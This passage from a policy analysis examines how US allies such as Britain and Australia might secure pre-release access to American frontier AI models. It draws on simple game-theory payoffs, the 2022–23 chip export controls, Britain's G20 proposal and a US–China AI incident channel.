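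Repetition can sustain the joint arrangement even in the second version, because new models appear every few months and allies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose that once A deals alone, B does so in every later round. By dealing alone, A then gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in each later one. If the chance of a further round is always *d*, A can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) later rounds, so it does better by staying in the joint arrangement when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) > 1. This means *d* > 1/3, which is a low threshold. But B can respond only if it finds out what A has done, and private deals over an unpublished framework make that difficult. Secrecy might help Washington in this way too, whether or not officials intend it.

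### Which version fits Britain

Britain's decision to lobby alone in September fits both tables, since in each an ally should deal alone if the others already are. That was the situation in September, when ENISA had received Mythos 5 through talks with Anthropic and there was no joint request on frontier models for Britain to abandon. The episode therefore doesn't show that Britain would have abandoned a joint effort if one had existed.

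Telling the two versions apart requires knowing whether Britain values its private deal more than a joint arrangement. The deal looks good on paper, because British testers can again work on some of the leading models before release, which few other governments can do. Britain also had unusual assets to lobby with, including AISI's expertise and a king whom technology executives are glad to meet. According to NDTV Profit, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring about the conversations that led to the reversal.

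The deal may not last, though. Washington has interrupted AISI's access once, its promises are hard to make binding, and neither government has published the terms. If early access is worth 5 to Britain while it lasts and there is a 40% chance it will lapse before it does any good, it is worth 3 on average. That discount turns the second table back into the first. Narayan seemed to have a similar risk in mind when he warned against assuming any outcome was permanent. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also reports that he planned to argue for developing more technology in Britain to gain a greater say over AI, which would make little sense if ministers thought the deal had solved their problem.

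The first version is probably closer to the truth for Britain, but this judgement about durability rests on thin evidence. Britain has kept both options open. In his speech to the UN on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to work for global AI standards and announced a separate AI partnership with the United States on critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Two days later, Politico reported that Washington had asked developers to make British testers wait.

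The tables show no gain for the ally left behind, but Australia gains a little from Britain's deal because AISI publishes much of its work and has agreed to share findings with Australia. The tables also show the same payoffs for both allies, whereas a small country without a testing institute might get 1 by dealing alone where Britain gets 5. That country would want a joint arrangement far more than Britain, which has the least need of one, but it could not lead one as Britain could.

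### The chip controls of October 2022

An American official might answer that allies can join later. The United States acted first on chips, and two important allies joined within a year.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips, without waiting for other governments to adopt similar rules. American companies make only part of that equipment. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, and is the only maker of the most advanced machines. The Dutch government had already kept those machines from China, but ASML could still sell slightly older ones that were good enough for many advanced chips. Japan's Nikon also makes lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron supplies other essential tools. If Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling,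 American toolmakers would have lost Chinese customers to competitors, and China would have kept much of its supply.

Washington therefore needed Japan and the Netherlands to change their own rules. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023, less than four months after the American controls, and did not publish it. In March, Japan announced restrictions on 23 types of equipment, which took effect on 23 July. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, nearly eleven months after the American ones.

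Japan and the Netherlands kept some power despite joining late. Each wrote its own list, and neither named China in it. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made chip tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable rules of their own. It did not exempt South Korea or Singapore. The precedent also gives allies some cause for concern, because in October 2023, weeks after the Dutch rules took effect, Washington extended its own controls to some ASML machines that the Dutch had left out.

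The case supports the claim that allies can be brought in afterwards, but only where the United States cannot achieve its aim without them. With frontier models, it mostly can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, so the NSA can review their models whether or not Tokyo agrees, and no Dutch or Japanese company sells an equivalent model that would defeat the purpose. An ally unhappy with the framework has nothing comparable to ASML's machines to withhold.

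Delay would also do more harm. OpenAI can go from one major model to the next in under three months, and defenders may have only a few months' lead over attackers, so eleven months is a long time to wait to be included.

The United States does depend on allies elsewhere in the supply chain. It relies on Dutch and Japanese tools, and on South Korea for much of the specialised memory in AI chips. Washington also still wants help with chip controls. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) mentions Dutch opposition to a new measure to limit China's access to chips, a measure Anthropic's chief executive supports. The Dutch government could offer its cooperation in exchange for early testing and notice of cut-offs.

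Governments rarely use a company's exports as leverage, and for good reasons. The company wants to sell, trade ministries and cyber agencies have different priorities, and Washington could respond by restricting chips or models that the Netherlands needs. The Netherlands could not credibly threaten to cut off American chipmakers, since that would hurt ASML first. It could more realistically offer help with controls on China in return for access, but each ally that gives such help through Pax Silica without asking for access leaves the others with less to trade.

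### Britain's G20 proposal

Burnham wants to negotiate jointly through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. He told the UN that he would seek one set of principles and standards for all countries, partly to give governments the "transparency and access" to prepare for AI's risks, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice.

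On 30 November UK Prime Minister Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles: human control of AI, transparency about what laboratories discover, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of the technology's benefits. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reports that he cited a letter from AISI, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. None of the four principles mentions access to models. Independent verification might require it, but a company could satisfy that principle by hiring an American auditor, without giving British testers access.

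The United States had sought a different outcome. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would ask G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. The next day all the members endorsed the American-backed text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The published text does not call on members to avoid new regulatory bodies, although Bloomberg's report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), says it does. Ministers agreed to rely on existing rules where possible, limit new ones to real gaps, and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. They also promised to promote voluntary cooperation.

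A voluntary compact of the kind Burnham describes would be consistent with those words, but a binding one would be harder to defend because American officials could quote the line about sovereignty against it. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence.

enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, describes a plan in two steps. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, many of them already under discussion. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Some in London doubt that the plan is ready. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

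The timetable is also slow. Burnham told the committee that the Manchester summit in November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. Yet Politico's sources expected no separate technology session at the Miami summit this December, and a former British negotiator did not expect detailed talks until 2027. The US framework will be more than fifteen months old by the Manchester summit.

A more basic problem with the G20, for allies that want early access, is that China and Russia are members. Washington will not promise pre-release access to every member on equal terms, so any standard that all members accept is likely to leave access out. A smaller group would have a better chance of including it. One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the approach might have to resemble "a coalition of the willing", and another said that success would be a huge victory for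 middle powers. Such a group could adopt rules without the United States, for example that member governments will buy only models that one of their institutes has tested. This would put pressure on American developers, who want those governments as customers. It would also invite the complaint that members who signed the June statement on AI opportunity had promised to put growth before regulation.

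Parts of the idea have support outside government. The governor of the Bank of England has called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Buckingham Palace on 4 December for the launch of ten principles on responsible AI. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". But The National notes that they are not meant to shape future regulation. A general commitment to transparency also would not have got AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1.

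American resistance also gives allies less reason to stay in a joint arrangement. The payoff of 4 in the first table assumes that a joint request has a fair chance of success. Suppose a joint arrangement is worth 6 to each ally if Washington agrees and 1 if it refuses, since allies could still share their own test results. With a 60% chance of agreement, the average is 4. Below 40%, the average falls under the 3 that an ally can get by leaving, so even allies that trust one another completely would leave. Britain could therefore improve its plan's chances by first requesting something Washington might grant, such as a private copy of the framework's procedure, and asking for access later.

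### The US-China incident channel

China has obtained something in writing from Washington that allies have not. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House said that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's government confirmed this in almost the same words, except for the American term "super intelligence".

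A channel between rivals is meant to keep accidents from escalating. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. Australia never suspected that the United States had ordered the intrusion into the Medicare portal, so it had less need of a hotline to prevent escalation. It needed an early warning, which a channel could also provide.

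The talks with Beijing may cover more than emergencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Allies could fairly ask why they cannot read how the United States reviews models when its officials plan to discuss the subject with China. But sharing best practices is not the same as sharing the framework, and Bessent did not offer China the text, the classified threshold or a model.

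The channel is also more limited than it sounds. In mid-November VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the emergency mechanism was not yet working and that the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. Public statements did not explain who would staff the mechanism or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account mentioned closer cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

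No allied government has announced an equivalent channel with Washington. Close allies may not need one for ordinary cyber threats, because their intelligence agencies already talk with US agencies every day, and the British partnership on critical infrastructure may include warnings about AI. These private links are probably quicker than anything between Washington and Beijing. But only some allies have them, and no public evidence shows that they cover an accident during an American company's training run, which US officials may not know about themselves.

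An allied channel would need a definition of an incident, a contact on each side who answers at any hour, and a requirement that American developers promptly report incidents to US officials. The San Francisco working group on security and resilience could work out the first two without new legislation. Australia and Japan could take part in that work, but Canada has not joined Pax Silica and would have to make its own arrangements.
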